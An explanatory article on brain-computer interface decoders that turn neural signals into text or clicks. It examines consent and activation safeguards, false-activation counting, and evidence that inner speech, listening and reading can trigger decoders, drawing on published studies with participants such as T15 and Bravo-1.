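# Consent and activation safeguards for AI decoders of neural signals

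## How neural decoders work and how their unintended outputs are counted

A brain–computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into text, sound or device commands. Researchers develop implanted BCIs mainly for people who have lost speech or movement, for example from a brainstem stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a progressive disease of the motor nerves. One man with ALS, known as T15, could type 6.3 words a minute with a head-operated mouse. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report that with electrodes in his speech motor cortex, he averaged 56 words a minute over nearly two years. He used the BCI mostly at home with no researcher present, and kept a full-time job.

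A BCI's decoder is a trained model that maps recorded neural signals to phonemes (the sounds that make up words), words, movements or clicks. Most speech decoders work from attempted speech, in which the user tries to speak, with or without sound or visible movement. But the same brain areas are also active when a person thinks in words, listens to someone else or sleeps, so a decoder can produce output the user didn't intend.

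Activation safeguards are the parts of the system that keep unintended output from reaching a screen, a loudspeaker or another person. They matter for consent as well as convenience, because someone who agrees to surgery and recording has not agreed to broadcast every half-formed sentence. Whether that limit holds in practice depends on engineering details, such as where in the processing chain a signal can be stopped and how often the safeguards fail to stop it.

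### One sentence, from electrode to loudspeaker

One sentence that T15 marked as correctly decoded is "can you turn on the air conditioning i am getting hot". Its eleven words take him about 13 seconds at about 50 words a minute.

While he attempts it, 256 electrodes record voltages from a strip of cortex that helps drive the muscles of speech. The computer filters each signal and reduces it to two numbers. One is the number of times the voltage crosses a set level, a rough tally of nearby neurons firing. The other is the power in the frequency band where those firings show up. For speech, the software groups these numbers into bins of 20 milliseconds, so each bin holds 512 numbers and the whole sentence fills about 660 bins. Other sites in the same clinical trial, BrainGate2, process signals in much the same way. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*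 (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports bins of 10 or 20 milliseconds, depending on the site.

The bins go into a neural network, which outputs a probability for each of 41 labels every 80 milliseconds. Thirty-nine of the labels are the phonemes of American English. The other two, "silence" and "blank", are easy to confuse.

Training requires the blank because T15 cannot speak intelligibly, so nobody knows exactly when he attempted the "k" of "can". The training method, connectionist temporal classification, therefore accepts any timing that yields the right phonemes in the right order. The blank fills the steps at which no new phoneme begins. The software later merges repeats and deletes the blanks, so that "K, K, blank, AE, N, N" becomes "K, AE, N", or "can". Unlike the blank, the silence label, or silence token, has a meaning. In the training labels that Kunz and colleagues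 print, it marks the gaps between words, and more generally it means that a speech decoder should produce nothing. It matters for safeguards because a developer can attach it to any stretch of brain activity that should yield no text.

A language model then turns the phoneme probabilities into words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. If the network cannot tell whether the last vowel belongs to "hot" or "hut", a model trained on ordinary text corrects the error by ranking "hot" far above "hut" after "I am getting". Such confusions are common. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same man, found that errors tended to occur between phonemes that the mouth forms in similar ways. When T15 stops speaking, larger models rescore the candidate sentences, which took a median of 1.8 seconds with the newer of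 his two networks.

This step corrects many sentences, but it also makes fluent text weak evidence that the user meant it. The language model can output only real words, so it turns stray phoneme evidence into real words too. T15 rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct, though nothing in the sentence shows the mistake.

The words appear on a monitor a fraction of a second after he attempts them. At the end he can correct the text, rate its accuracy, and have it read aloud by a synthetic voice or typed into his computer.

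### Clicks and cursors

A cursor decoder performs a simpler task. In T15's system, a small network outputs a velocity for the pointer every 10 milliseconds. During training, the researchers set the correct velocity to zero whenever the pointer was touching its target, assuming that T15 was then trying to hold still. This gives the network examples of stillness on a target, which is not quite the same as stillness while the user is watching television. T15 turns cursor control on and off separately, with a button he selects by gaze.

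Click decoders output one of two labels. *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface...* (Candrea, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes one for another man with ALS, who had 128 electrodes on the surface of his brain. Every 100 milliseconds, a network classified the last second of activity as "rest" or "grasp", depending on whether he seemed to be trying to close his hand. When enough of the latest seven results were "grasp", the system clicked and then ignored everything for one second, so that a single attempt could not count twice. The click selected whichever row or letter the spelling program was highlighting.

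Half a second of the wrong brain activity is enough to make a click decoder press a button. The signal doesn't pass through a language model first, and the decoder doesn't wait for the end of a sentence.

### Where output can stop

In both kinds of system, a designer can interrupt the chain at several points, which differ in how much of the chain has already run.

| Point | What the safeguard holds back | What has already happened |
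|---|---|---|
| Before decoding | Neural features do not reach the decoder | The electrodes have recorded the activity |
| Inside the decoder | The network outputs silence instead of phonemes | The network has processed the activity |
| Between decoder and display | Decoded words stay off the screen | The words exist in the computer |
| Before release | The system does not speak, send or type the text | The user, and anyone near the screen, may have read it |
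| At storage | The system saves no recording or transcript | The output may have appeared as usual |

The earliest safeguard is a separate detector that passes signals to the decoder only when the user seems to be trying to speak. In *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023) prefer this to a decoder that is always engaged, for both efficiency and mental privacy. They also point out that users cannot physically switch off the implants in current speech BCIs. An off switch therefore has to act on the data stream or the decoding, after the electrodes have recorded the signals.

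Kunz and colleagues tried two of the later stops. In one, they trained the network to give the silence label during inner speech, which is words a person says in their mind without trying to move their mouth. In the other, they let the decoder run but suppressed all output until the language model detected a chosen phrase. The user can see an empty screen in both cases, but the second is quite different for privacy because the computer has already worked out the words.

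Release is the step at which decoded content reaches another person or a device, and it can happen earlier than the designer intended. T15 decides whether the synthetic voice reads a sentence aloud, but the words appear on a monitor before he decides, so a visitor beside him can read them. His system also has a privacy mode, which works at the last point in the table. In this mode the decoder runs as normal, but the software saves neither neural data nor text. This protects him from a later analyst, but a visitor can still read the monitor.

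### Whether speech comes out, and what it contains

These stops give the user executory control but leave guidance control mostly unchanged. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024) describes executory control as control over whether any speech comes out and, in part, what speech, since the user selects a goal and starts it. Guidance control covers how the speech then takes shape, and it lets speakers adjust their wording as they talk. The distinction comes from an earlier philosophical paper, *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, which treats guidance as control over how a chosen act is carried out.

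Word accuracy and executory control are independent. A decoder that transcribed every passing thought without a mistake would give its user no executory control, while a device with a dependable switch would provide that control even if its text were garbled. A false activation is output or a command that the system produces when the user intended none. It is a failure of executory control, so better word accuracy does not fix it.

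Language models mostly affect unintended outputs that differ from what the user meant to say. They fill gaps in the neural evidence with likely words, and van Stuijvenberg and colleagues worry that a user may come to accept a sentence that is only close to what they meant. Sankaran and colleagues reply that unaided decoding is so inaccurate that a language model brings the output nearer to the user's intention. That argument is reasonable for now, but it gets harder to defend once the model starts completing sentences instead of correcting them.

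Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues class a pause for the user to read the text before release as executory control only, because the user accepts or rejects a finished draft and does not shape it along the way. The pause also slows conversation, which may matter little when someone is consenting to an operation but quite a lot when they are trying to make a joke.

### What word error rate leaves out

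The standard score for a speech BCI is word error rate. It counts the changes needed to turn the decoded text into the intended text:

word error rate = (inserted words + deleted words + substituted words) ÷ words in the intended text

If the decoder had written "conditioner" for "conditioning" in T15's sentence, the rate would be 1 in 11, or about 9%. The rate can exceed 100%. Kunz and colleagues give the example of a decoder that outputs the correct sentence five times and scores 400%, because four of the copies have to be deleted.

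The measure needs an intended text to compare against, so researchers usually put sentences on a screen and ask the user to say them. The user is therefore trying to speak in every trial. T15's best result, 99.2% word accuracy, comes from sessions of this kind and shows how well the system decodes attempted speech. In the idle state, where the system is running but the user does not mean to control it, the intended text has zero words. The formula then divides by zero, so the measure is undefined no matter how much text the decoder produces.

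A speech decoder can also spend most of its running time with no speech to decode. T15 communicated 1,960,163 words at an average of 56 a minute, or roughly 580 hours of speaking, during 3,801 hours of personal use. By this rough estimate, he was attempting speech about 15% of the time. The rest included cursor use, text correction, other activities, and periods when the BCI was on but he was not using it. For nearly all of that remaining time, the speech decoder should have produced no output.

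His ratings at home come closer to real conditions, but they do not show how often the decoder produced sentences he did not intend. Of 183,060 sentences, he marked 53.3% as fully correct, repaired another 12.9% himself, and rated 26.1% as mostly correct, which leaves just under 8% as incorrect. The scale had no option for "I was not trying to say anything", so any sentence the decoder produced from idle activity would, if he rated it, presumably be counted as incorrect, along with sentences he attempted that were decoded wrongly. In their 2024 article, Card and colleagues wrote that the system rarely detected speech falsely, but the main text gives no rate.

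In their review *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) separate decoding of content from detection of the user's state, and decline to pool scores from different tasks. Word error rate does not settle comparisons even of content decoding, because research groups use it inconsistently, as He, Siok and Wang (2026) find in *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*. *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations should cover safeguards against unintended decoding as well as accuracy. That seems right, and it requires a different count from those used for accuracy.

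### Counting activations

Engineers count both false activations and missed activations, in which the user intended output or a command and none came. They often report missed activations through sensitivity, the share of real attempts that the system detects. The rate of false activations depends heavily on the denominator.

Laboratories tend to count errors per trial because the experimenter knows what the user was supposed to do in each one. When Kunz and colleagues tested their unlocking phrase, the system responded correctly in 79 of 80 trials. A correct response meant output after the phrase or no output without it, so the score combines missed outputs with unintended ones, and 80 trials are few for measuring a rare error. A per-trial score also doesn't show how many errors to expect over an afternoon of use.

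Unintended outputs can be counted per hour of recording. *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* describes running a participant's daytime click decoder afterwards on 86.2 hours of brain recordings from 17 nights, during a period when the participant was not using the BCI at night. The decoder produced 245 unintended clicks an hour, plus 13 an hour of a second command called an escape. At about five hours of recording per night, that is about 1,240 clicks a night.

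The same researchers also counted the nights with errors, which were all 17. This is a much coarser measure, since a decoder that misfired only once a night would also have scored 17 out of 17. But the number of nights with at least one false alarm may matter most to a caregiver asleep in the next room.

Small error rates per decision can turn into large numbers per hour. Take a detector that examines idle brain activity in one-second windows and errs on 1% of them. Its maker could fairly call it 99% accurate on idle windows. An hour has 3,600 such windows, so the detector fires about 36 times an hour, and 288 times in an eight-hour night. To bring it down to one false activation a night, the error rate would have to fall to 1 in 28,800 windows, or about 0.0035%. (This treats every bad window as a separate activation. Real errors probably bunch together, so that some hours would be quiet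 and others much worse than the average.)

The share of unintended activations rises when the user rarely tries to use the device. If a person makes 20 real attempts in an hour and the detector catches 98% of them, there are about 20 true activations and 36 false ones. Nearly two-thirds of the activations in that hour are unintended, even though the detector looks excellent on both measures.

The number of false activations depends as much on the length of the window as on the percentage. *Towards Development of a 3-State Self-Paced Brain-Computer Interface* (2007) describes an early system that users could operate at their own pace. A 1% false positive rate in that system meant one false activation every six seconds on average, or 600 an hour, which the paper describes as unsuitable for real use. The percentage is the same as in the example above, but the hourly count is almost 17 times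 higher because the system made decisions more often. A click decoder that makes a decision every 10 milliseconds would misfire once a second at 1% with no further filtering. Newer designs use votes and lock-out periods for this reason.

### Moving the threshold

A detector usually produces a score, and a threshold sets how high that score must be to trigger an output. Scores from real attempts are higher on average than scores from idle activity, but the two ranges overlap. Raising the threshold therefore excludes more idle activity but also more weak or hurried attempts.

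Candrea and colleagues kept the same decoder but lowered the voting threshold partway through their study. At first, all seven of the latest votes had to be for "grasp"; later, any four of the seven were enough.

| Median result | Seven votes of seven | Four votes of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts detected | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| False clicks per hour of spelling | 1.74 | 6.03 |
| Delay until the click appeared | 0.93 s | 0.68 s |
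| Correct characters per minute | 9.1 | 10.2 |

The gains in speed were statistically significant, but the rise in false clicks was not, and the rise in detected attempts narrowly missed significance. The table therefore illustrates the direction of the trade-off better than its size. The hours in the second row are hours of active spelling, when the man was making around eleven correct clicks a minute. The study did not measure how often the detector would fire while he was doing something else, such as eating.

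He had asked for the change because he preferred a more responsive system, even if it made more mistakes. That preference is sensible in a spelling program, where he can delete a wrong letter. He might have chosen differently if each click had sent a message or called a nurse. T15 can adjust this trade-off with an on-screen setting, which controls what share of the 10-millisecond decisions within a 70-millisecond window must be for "click" before the system presses the mouse button.

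Retraining can also shift the balance between missed and false activations, sometimes unintentionally. When Candrea and colleagues simulated detectors updated with data from earlier spelling sessions, sensitivity rose from 97.3% to 99.1%, but false clicks rose from about 9 an hour to 38. A developer who checked only sensitivity would have seen an improvement. Reducing both errors at once requires less overlap between the decoder's scores when the user is trying to communicate and its scores at other times, and that overlap depends on what the user's brain is doing at those other times.

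## Brain activity that decoders mistake for an attempt to communicate

A BCI user who is not trying to communicate may be reading, following a conversation or rehearsing an argument in their head. Card and colleagues report that the text decoder in T15's home system runs continuously, so it processes the activity in his speech motor cortex at those times too.

*Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* argues that motor neurons are only weakly active unless a person deliberately tries to speak, and that this greatly lowers the chance of decoding any message without such an attempt. Recordings from inside the cortex support the claim about weak activity, but such activity can still carry a good deal of information about words.

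### Seven words in seven conditions

The most detailed evidence comes from Kunz and colleagues' study of four BrainGate2 participants, including T15. Two of the others, T12 and T16, were women whose speech was unintelligible, because of ALS in T12 and a stroke in T16. The fourth, T17, was a 33-year-old man with ALS who could move only his eyes.

The researchers picked seven one-syllable words with no sounds in common, including "ban" and "were". They recorded each participant trying to say the words aloud, mouthing them, listening to a recording of them and reading them silently. They also recorded three kinds of inner speech: imagining the mouth movements, imagining the sound of one's own voice, and imagining someone else's. A simple classifier then predicted the word from half a second of neural activity. Random guesses would be right 14.3% of the time.

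In three participants, a classifier using signals from electrodes in the lower part of the speech motor cortex beat chance in all seven conditions. It identified 72.6% of the words correctly when T12 imagined the mouth movements, compared with 97.9% when she tried to speak aloud. For T16, it did better when she listened (92.1%) than when she tried to speak (80.0%). Timing may explain part of this difference. The audio she listened to started at the same moment in every trial, whereas the activity for her own attempts peaked between two and four seconds after the cue, and the classifier used only half a second of it. T17's electrodes, which were in slightly different places, picked up most kinds of inner speech, and one array also picked up activity from listening.

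These percentages measure how well the word involved can be identified from cortical activity. They are not false activation rates, because the classifier always had to choose one of the seven words.

### A smaller copy of attempted speech

Inner speech in motor cortex would not affect a decoder that tracked only the patterns of activity for attempted speech, if inner and attempted speech used separate patterns. Earlier studies of arm movements found this kind of separation between preparing to reach and reaching.

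Kunz and colleagues compared the neural activity for attempted speech, inner speech, listening and reading. They treated each of seven words as a point in a space with 128 dimensions, one for each neural measurement from an array, so that the words formed a shape in each condition. They compared the shapes by correlating the activity for the same words across conditions, and compared their sizes by measuring the distances between words. In most arrays, the shapes were strongly correlated, but the one for attempted speech was the largest. When T12 imagined mouth movements, the distances between words were about 52% of those for speaking aloud. The neural activity for inner speech therefore looks like a weaker version of that for attempted speech.

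A decoder trained on attempted speech might therefore also respond to the weaker signals of inner speech. To test this, the researchers trained networks only on sentences that participants T12, T15 and T16 had tried to say, using a 50-word vocabulary, and then tested them on the same participants' inner speech. The networks did better than chance for all three participants.

"Better than chance" is a low standard here, because the researchers set chance by shuffling the decoded sentences so that they no longer matched the intended ones. Output that beats chance bears some relation to the sentence in the person's mind but could still be a poor transcript. T12's decoder had a very high error rate because it produced many more words than she had imagined, including duplicates. A listener would learn little from that output, which is reassuring about privacy, but it is still a bad safeguard failure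 because the decoder produced a stream of words while she was making no attempt to speak.

This test may overstate how often a system in daily use would confuse attempted speech with inner speech. Participants performed the two in separate blocks of trials, and the analysis subtracted each block's average activity to correct for drift in the recordings. The subtraction also removed any overall difference between trying to speak and only imagining it. When the team later mixed the two at random within a block, they found a clear overall difference, which they call a motor-intent dimension and which a decoder can learn to use.

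*Encoding of speech modes and loudness in ventral precentral gyrus* (Srinivasan, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about treating inner speech as very quiet speech that a volume threshold could exclude. The researchers asked participants T15 and T16 to attempt six words in four ways, from silent mouthing to loud speech, and could tell the four apart with 94% and 89% accuracy. The activity that distinguished the loudness levels was largely separate from the activity that distinguished the words. A weak word signal is therefore different from a signal that the person means to speak softly. The experiment had no inner speech or listening condition, so it does not show where either would fall on the loudness scale.

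The strength of inner speech may also vary. In *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* (2026), Cohen and Zhang scanned eight healthy volunteers while they repeated syllables such as "ba" in their heads, either softly or loudly. Loud inner speech produced more activity in speech motor areas, so an emphatic thought might cross a decoder's fixed threshold when a calm one would not. But the effect appeared only in an analysis that applies to those eight people. The analysis that could have generalised to other people found no significant effect.

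### Inner speech on request

Some users would like the decoder to pick up inner speech. T12, T15 and T16 all preferred it to attempted speech because it took less physical effort and looked more neutral to other people. The brain implant company Neuralink is also working on decoding inner speech, and Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that its VOICE trial has produced audible words this way.

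Kunz and colleagues built a decoder that reads inner speech in real time. They trained it on up to an hour of silently spoken sentences plus older recordings of attempted speech. With a 50-word vocabulary, word error rates were 14% for participant T15, 24% for T12 and 33% for T16. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which only T15 and T16 tried, error rates ranged from 26% to 54% across three sessions.

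In the better results, the decoders got about three words in four right, which is enough to follow many sentences. But conditions were favourable: participants read a sentence from the screen, repeated it silently using a technique they had chosen, and did nothing else. T15 settled on imagining his mouth moving while a well-known actor's voice came out. The large-vocabulary decoders also kept retraining during the session, and the three tests contained only 15, 29 and 25 sentences.

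So these error rates apply to deliberate, carefully produced inner speech. They are weak evidence about unplanned inner speech, which is the greater worry for privacy. Unplanned inner speech is hard to study because asking someone to think in words makes it instructed. The team therefore set tasks that most people would find easier with words, and never mentioned words in the instructions.

### Remembering arrows

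In the first task, T12 saw three arrows, such as up, right, up. After a delay, the arrows disappeared and she moved a joystick in those directions. Nobody told her how to remember the sequence, but silently repeating "up, right, up" is an obvious way to do it.

Using the two seconds of activity before she moved, the researchers trained classifiers to tell apart pairs of sequences that differed in one position. The classifiers performed better than chance (50%) for all three positions.

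This could have been a sign that she was preparing to move her hand, so the team ran two control tasks. One used a single arrow, which required the same kind of joystick movement but gave her almost nothing to rehearse. The other showed three connected lines for her to draw, which she could remember as a picture. The classifiers could not detect the direction above chance in either task.

The line task changed two things at once, since T12 drew with a pen instead of using a joystick. A further experiment is more convincing because it held the cues and hand movements constant. She saw arrows each time but was told to remember them either in words or as an image. She made no errors with either method, and the directions were easier to decode at all three positions when she used words. Classifiers trained on her attempts to *say* direction words also worked above chance on her silent rehearsal,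 which is hard to explain if the signal came from her hand.

T16 did a smaller version of the task, and the results were weaker. Only the first arrow in the sequence was decodable, and only once she had started to respond. When she was told to use words, accuracy for that arrow averaged 61%. The task apparently draws on speech motor cortex to different degrees in different people, or at different moments. Two participants are too few to say which pattern is more common.

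### Counting shapes

The second task came closer to reading out a train of thought. T15 and T16 looked at a grid of 100 coloured shapes and counted the 10 to 20 of one kind, such as blue triangles. The other shapes were distractions, meant to encourage participants to keep a running count in their heads.

The team ran the neural activity through the decoder trained on instructed inner speech. They replaced its usual language model with one that could output only the words "one" to "twenty" and did not take the previous number into account. An ordinary language model is more likely to output "four" after "three", so it could have produced a rising count by itself.

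The decoded numbers rose as the participants counted, by an average of 0.48 per step for T15 and 0.33 for T16. A perfect transcript of counting in ones would rise by 1 per step. When the researchers applied the same method to ordinary silently spoken sentences, they found no such trend.

The decoder detected much less of the count when it used its normal large-vocabulary language model. It produced an average of 0.45 number words per trial for T15 and 2.0 for T16, though each trial involved counting to at least ten. In ordinary sentences the averages were 0.0 and 0.09, so the difference is real, but an eavesdropper could not have recovered the count. NINDS, the US neurology institute that helped fund the work, overstated the result when it wrote in its plain-language summary that a speech BCI could decode the counted numbers. The decoder picked up traces of counting, and they were clearest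 when the researchers had limited the possible answers to numbers.

### Thinking freely

The third task was the most open-ended. The researchers gave T15 and T16 on-screen prompts to think about something made of words, such as song lyrics or a film quote, or about something from their own lives, such as their morning routine. Other prompts were to clear their minds. The researchers later ran the inner speech decoder on the recordings and counted the words it produced.

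| Average words decoded per trial | T15 | T16 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about something verbal | 22.3 | 9.3 |
| Thinking about their own lives | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| Clearing their minds | 5.8 | 4.6 |

For both participants, the decoder produced significantly more words when they were thinking verbally than when they cleared their minds, in trials of similar length. But Kunz and colleagues describe most of the output as gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. They chose not to publish the text, partly to protect the participants' privacy and partly because they could not tell whether it matched what the participants had been thinking.

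There was no correct transcript to check against, so the results are little more than word counts, which show that the decoder was more active when people thought in words. The bottom row may matter more for everyday use, because the decoder produced about five words per trial even when participants were trying to think of nothing. In a working system, these words would have been false activations, though a decoder for attempted speech should be less sensitive to inner speech than this one, which was trained to detect it.

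The three tasks provide good evidence that uninstructed inner speech reaches the motor cortex in some people, but how often this happens in ordinary life is unknown. All three were designed to encourage verbal thinking, and no more than two participants did each one. Some people also report little or no inner monologue. Much private thought may never take the form of sentences, in which case better electrodes would not find sentences in it.

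### Listening to someone else

Listening is a more everyday problem than inner speech because every conversation involves it. A decoder that responds to the other person's voice could talk over them or answer for the user.

Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t put words in my mouth*, tested this with five epilepsy patients who could speak normally. Surgeons had placed electrode grids on their brains to prepare for epilepsy treatment, and the patients had agreed to an extra grid over the part of the cortex that controls the face. In one task, the patients sometimes spoke the syllables "do, re, mi, fa, so, la, ti" aloud and sometimes mouthed them silently. In the other, they kept still and silent while they watched and heard a woman pronounce the same syllables.

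The researchers trained a classifier on the speaking task to label each 0.7-second segment as one of the seven syllables or as rest. They trained one version on spoken syllables and another on mouthed ones, because people who need a BCI can't produce normal speech. On the speaking task, the spoken version averaged 85.1% accuracy and the mouthed version 83.3%, against chance levels of about 63% and 64%. They then ran both versions on the listening task, where every segment should have been labeled "rest".

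| Segments wrongly labelled as speech | Spoken version: average (range) | Mouthed version: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing a syllable | 36.6% (4.3–92.9%) | 27.7% (1.4–98.6%) |
| Pauses in the listening task | 23.3% (0–81.8%) | 24.5% (0–96.6%) |
| Pauses in the speaking task | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The ranges are more informative than the averages. Each person heard 70 syllables. With the spoken version, the classifier gave false positives for 3 of them in the least affected person and 65 in the most affected. Leaving out the most affected person lowers the average considerably, to about 22%. For the mouthed version, leaving out the highest score lowers the average from 28% to 10%.

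Even so, the spoken version misfired more often on heard syllables than on pauses in every participant. (With five people, the statistical test that Schippers and colleagues used can reach significance only if all five differ in the same direction, and it did.)

The number of electrodes that responded to both speaking and listening did not predict how badly the classifier performed. In one participant, none of the 11 electrodes that responded to speaking aloud also responded to listening, but the classifier still misfired. It used every electrode on the grid, including those whose responses were too weak to be significant individually. Leaving out the electrodes that respond to sound probably wouldn't fix the problem.

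### How much was drift?

The pauses in the listening task suggest a second cause. Nobody was speaking during them, but the classifiers still labeled about a quarter of the segments as speech, compared with around 1% of pauses in the speaking task. Something about the listening recordings themselves must have resembled speech.

Brain recordings drift from day to day, and three of the five participants had done the two tasks on different days. Schippers and colleagues had scaled all the signals against a separate three-minute rest recording, so they repeated the analysis with each task scaled against its own pauses. Misfires on heard syllables fell from 36.6% to 21.1% on average for the spoken version, and from 27.7% to 16.0% for the mouthed one. Misfires during the pauses in the listening task fell further, to 7.5% and 5.8%.

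The change did not help everyone:

| Participant | Gap between the two tasks | Misfires on heard syllables, spoken version | Misfires on heard syllables, mouthed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same day | Fell | Rose |
| 2 | Three days | Fell | Fell |
| 3 | Same day | Rose | Rose |
| 4 | One day | Fell | Fell |
| 5 | One day | Fell | Fell |

Schippers and colleagues found no consistent pattern in who benefited from rescaling, but the benefit may depend on the recording dates. Rescaling helped all three people who had done the tasks on different days, with both versions of the classifier. For the two who had done both tasks on the same day, it made results worse in three of four cases. Five people are too few to be sure, but this is what one would expect if rescaling corrects drift and does little about the response to speech itself. After rescaling, the highest individual rates were still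 40.0% and 41.4%.

Recalibration may also be inconvenient for a user at home. It requires a period when the user is certain to be neither speaking nor listening, and such a period can be hard to find there.

### Telling listening from speaking

A classifier trained without examples of listening cannot label it correctly. Schippers and colleagues therefore trained a new one to sort segments into speaking, listening and rest. It was right 91.7% of the time when participants spoke aloud and 90.8% when they mouthed the syllables, and its accuracy was above chance for all five people.

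Those scores look better than they are, because about three-quarters of the segments were rest, and a classifier that labeled every segment "rest" would have scored around 75%. An overall accuracy of 91.7% could therefore include errors on up to a third of the spoken and heard syllables. The speaking and listening segments also came from separate recordings, so the classifier may have partly learned differences between the recordings rather than between the activities. The result is good evidence that the two states can be separated, but weaker evidence of how reliably a working device would separate them.

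The design has other limits. The researchers cut the segments around the known start of each syllable, whereas a BCI has to detect when speech starts. Isolated syllables are also harder to tell apart than whole words. The participants were neither paralysed nor BCI users. The mouthed version partly answers that last objection because it did not depend on people hearing their own voices, but years of paralysis could strengthen or weaken the cortex's response to speech.

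### Reading and listening after paralysis

*Implications of shared motor and perceptual activations on the sensorimotor cortex* (Silva, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two people whose strokes had left them unable to speak, a man known as Bravo-1 and a woman known as Bravo-3. Both had electrode grids on the surface of the brain. In Bravo-3, 42 of 253 electrodes responded to attempted speech, listening and reading alike, compared with only 4 of 128 in Bravo-1.

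The researchers recorded the participants for long stretches while they listened to a podcast or read articles without trying to speak. Bravo-1 also spent six minutes recalling personal memories. The researchers then ran these recordings through a speech detector trained only on speech attempts and rest. At its worst, it misfired every 27.2 seconds for Bravo-3 and every 180 seconds for Bravo-1. Bravo-3 also had more shared electrodes, which fits the idea that the overlap causes false activations, but two people are too few to establish this.

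In a separate test, Bravo-3 alternated between trying to say single words and either reading or listening. False activations rose significantly with reading but not with listening. Schippers and colleagues did not test reading, which deserves attention because people who use a speech BCI check its output by reading it on a screen.

Silva and colleagues think their detector did better than the one in Schippers and colleagues' epilepsy study partly because theirs was a neural network and the other used a simpler linear method. The two studies' figures are hard to compare directly because one study reports a share of short segments and the other reports a rate over time.

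Silva and colleagues could not tell which of ten words either of the two surface-grid participants was reading. They could identify heard words only in Bravo-3, and only from her temporal lobe, which processes sound. Kunz and colleagues identified both read and heard words from motor cortex. The most likely reason for the difference is that the electrodes in the BrainGate2 trial penetrate the cortex and record from small groups of neurons, while a surface grid averages over many more.

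If so, the risk depends on the implant. With a surface grid, reading a private letter might trigger the decoder, but its output would probably be unrelated to the letter. That is less certain with penetrating electrodes, because their recordings, which make attempted speech easier to decode, also contain more information about what the user reads and hears.

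## Detecting an attempt to speak

The first time T15 used his BCI to say whatever he wanted, he talked to his daughter. Before each sentence, he had to wait for a square on the screen to turn from red to green. With a cue like that, the system doesn't need to detect attempts to speak, but the computer controls when the person can talk. Card and colleagues soon replaced the cue with automatic detection, so T15 could begin a sentence just by trying to speak.

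A speech detector estimates, many times a second, the probability that the user is attempting to speak, and the system produces words only when that probability is high enough. If the detector worked perfectly, neural activity from reading, listening and private thought would never become text. Published error rates are encouraging, but most come from short tests in which the user was nearly always about to speak.

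### From a probability to a decision

*Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* (Metzger, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual steps in detail. The participant was Bravo-1, the man who had lost his speech after a stroke and had a grid of surface electrodes.

1. Every 5 milliseconds, a neural network outputs a probability for each of four states: resting, preparing to speak, attempting to speak and attempting a hand movement.
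2. The software averages the speech probability over a short moving window, which smooths out flicker.
3. It compares the average with a threshold, giving a yes or a no.
4. A change from no to yes counts as the start of speech only if it lasts for a minimum time. The same rule applies in reverse at the end.

Engineers call the last step "de-bouncing", after the circuits that stop one press of a button from registering as several. In a later detector from the same research group, Silva and colleagues set the minimum at 100 consecutive estimates, or half a second. A burst of noise that crosses the threshold for 0.3 seconds therefore has no effect, but one that lasts 0.6 seconds still counts as speech. The system also cannot recognise a real attempt until it has lasted half a second.

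Most stray estimates are brief, so smoothing and the minimum duration remove them. These steps are much less effective against brain activity that resembles the activity during speech and lasts as long.

### What the training rewards

The detector's training labels are based mostly on timing. In Metzger and colleagues' task, a word appeared on the screen and Bravo-1 waited for a cue before silently attempting to say it. The researchers labelled the wait as preparation and the first second after the cue as speech. For attempted hand squeezes, they labelled the first two seconds after the cue as movement. They left out some ambiguous stretches and labelled everything else as rest, whatever he was thinking about.

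The network then learned by minimising a weighted error:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ wₙ log Q(ℓₙ | yₙ)

Here N is the number of time points, and Q(ℓₙ | yₙ) is the probability that the network assigned to the correct label ℓₙ given the neural signals yₙ. The weight wₙ was normally 1, but it rose to 1.1 when the network classified rest as speech, speech as a hand squeeze, or a hand squeeze as speech. Classifying an attempt to speak as rest kept the normal weight, so false activations from rest were penalized 10% more than missed activations. A developer more concerned about privacy than responsiveness could make this mild preference much stronger.

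Metzger and colleagues also guarded against the network learning the rhythm of the task. Cued attempts come at regular intervals, so a network could use that rhythm to predict speech. They let the network learn from no more than 500 milliseconds back in time, which is too short to pick up the rhythm.

Two other choices suit the laboratory better than the home. The researchers trained on equal numbers of examples from each of the four states, although in daily life rest greatly outnumbers speech. A network trained this way will tend to overrate speech relative to rest unless the threshold corrects for it. They set the threshold, the smoothing window and the minimum duration by an automated search, which minimised

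cost = (1 − detection score)² + 0.00025 × minimum duration

The detection score measures how well the detector found the attempts. The second term penalises long minimum durations because they make the user wait. The search ran on recordings of prompted speech attempts and hand squeezes, so it chose the settings that best distinguished speech attempts, hand squeezes and the pauses around them. It did not reward settings for avoiding false detections while the user read a newspaper.

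### One detection for every word

*Neuroprosthesis for Decoding Speech in a Paralyzed Person with Anarthria* (Moses, Metzger and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system for Bravo-1 that detected each attempted word separately. Bravo-1, who had anarthria (the loss of the ability to articulate speech), tried to say words from a list of 50. Each time the system detected an attempt, it sent four seconds of brain activity to a classifier, which estimated the word. A false detection could therefore add a word to his sentence.

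In a later analysis of recordings of 9,000 attempts, the detector missed 191, or about 2%. It also produced 968 detections that matched no attempt, roughly one in ten of all its detections. Moses and colleagues collected 9,800 such trials over 22 hours, which suggests a rate of nearly 50 false detections an hour. Prompting was continuous during those hours, with a new word about every eight seconds, and the rate in a quiet room might be higher or lower.

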